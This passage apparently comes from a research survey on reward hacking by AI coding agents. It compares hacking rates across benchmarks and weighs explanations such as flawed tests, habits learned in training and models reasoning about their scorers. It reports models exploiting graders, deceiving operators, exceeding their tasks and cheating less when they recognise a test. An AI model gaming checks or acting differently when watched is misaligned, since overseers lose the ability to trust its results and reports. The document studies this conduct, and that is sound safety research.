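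*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured hacking rates at three stages of training, though only in small models. It tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems outside the environment used for reinforcement learning. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% at the start to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. This comes closest to showing an increase with optimisation pressure. However, hacking rates alone don't show whether the models also wrote fewer correct programs, whereas the gold-reward curves did track answer quality.

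Newer models don't always hack more. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's tests, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, and 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5% respectively. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, also found a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that hacking had just moved to harder tasks. Developers can train against hacking as well as accidentally reward it, so a model's release date is a poor measure of how hard it was optimised for a flawed score.

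Reward hacking rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on a tracker by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for the same model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 30% for the model on a third benchmark, which is unfinished. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates and does not infer a general effect of model size from them.

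### Flawed tests

Many of these cases might reflect badly built tests more than hard optimisation. Closing loopholes removed almost nine-tenths of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark, and *EvilGenie* found far more hacking on ambiguous problems, though it included only nine such problems. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a hack. In one METR task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR decided to count this as hacking.

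The tail mechanism, too, requires a flawed test, since the flaw is the error in the proxy. The two explanations differ over how much search it takes to find the flaw. If a model uses a loophole in nearly every run, the loophole isn't in the tail of its current behaviour, though it may have been before training.

METR paid people to do well on the same tasks and knows of only one who hacked the way the models did, so flaws in the tasks alone don't explain why models and people behave differently. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

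### Habits from earlier training

METR's explanation is that models learned to cheat in training because cheating earned reward, and then did the same on similar tests. The larger increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found on coding tasks fits this explanation, because developers often use such tasks for reinforcement learning.

For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model then took harmful actions to obtain reward, but the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current task. Another Anthropic study found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom later reproduced some of this effect outside a company's own training environments in *(Some) Natural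 Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Under this explanation, optimisation can still have made hacking common, but the optimisation was for the training score, not for the score on the test where evaluators observed the hacking. Other kinds of training can also change how often a model hacks. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that merely discuss its tendency to hack can make it hack more or less. A difference in hacking rates between two models therefore does not prove that one was optimised harder for high scores.

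### Reasoning about the scorer

Best-of-n finds an exploit only when one appears among the candidates. A model that can read the scoring code and reason about it may find the same exploit on its first attempt. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics processor task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

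The agents in the Hugging Face incident also reasoned at length about their scorer. Agents that reason like this can often reach outcomes that random sampling would almost never produce, so the risk of an exploit would be much higher than its probability under blind search. Selection could still play a role, because training may have favoured models that reason this way.

Models may also cheat less when they can tell they are being tested. peralice added a line to one test prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. If it holds more widely, a model that rarely cheats on a recognisable benchmark could cheat more often elsewhere.

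### Which cases become public

Striking cases attract attention, and evaluators often look for them. METR first searched RE-Bench for unusually high scores, which is itself selection by proxy. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks and discovered many more, because most searches for high scores miss hacks that fail. METR chose to write about o3 because it had many examples from that model.

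The newsletter also reports that METR documented 44 incidents of agents exceeding their tasks or deceiving their operators. METR drew these incidents from public documents, private reports by companies and its own tests (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). The incidents show what agents can do, but calculating how often they do it would also require the number of runs without incidents. Companies also have some control over what outsiders publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

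Selective reporting can't explain the results of benchmarks that count every run. Undetected hacks bias those results downwards, so Thaman describes the measured rates as lower bounds. Neither benchmarks nor incident reports track the same model's behaviour throughout its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether it emerged suddenly.
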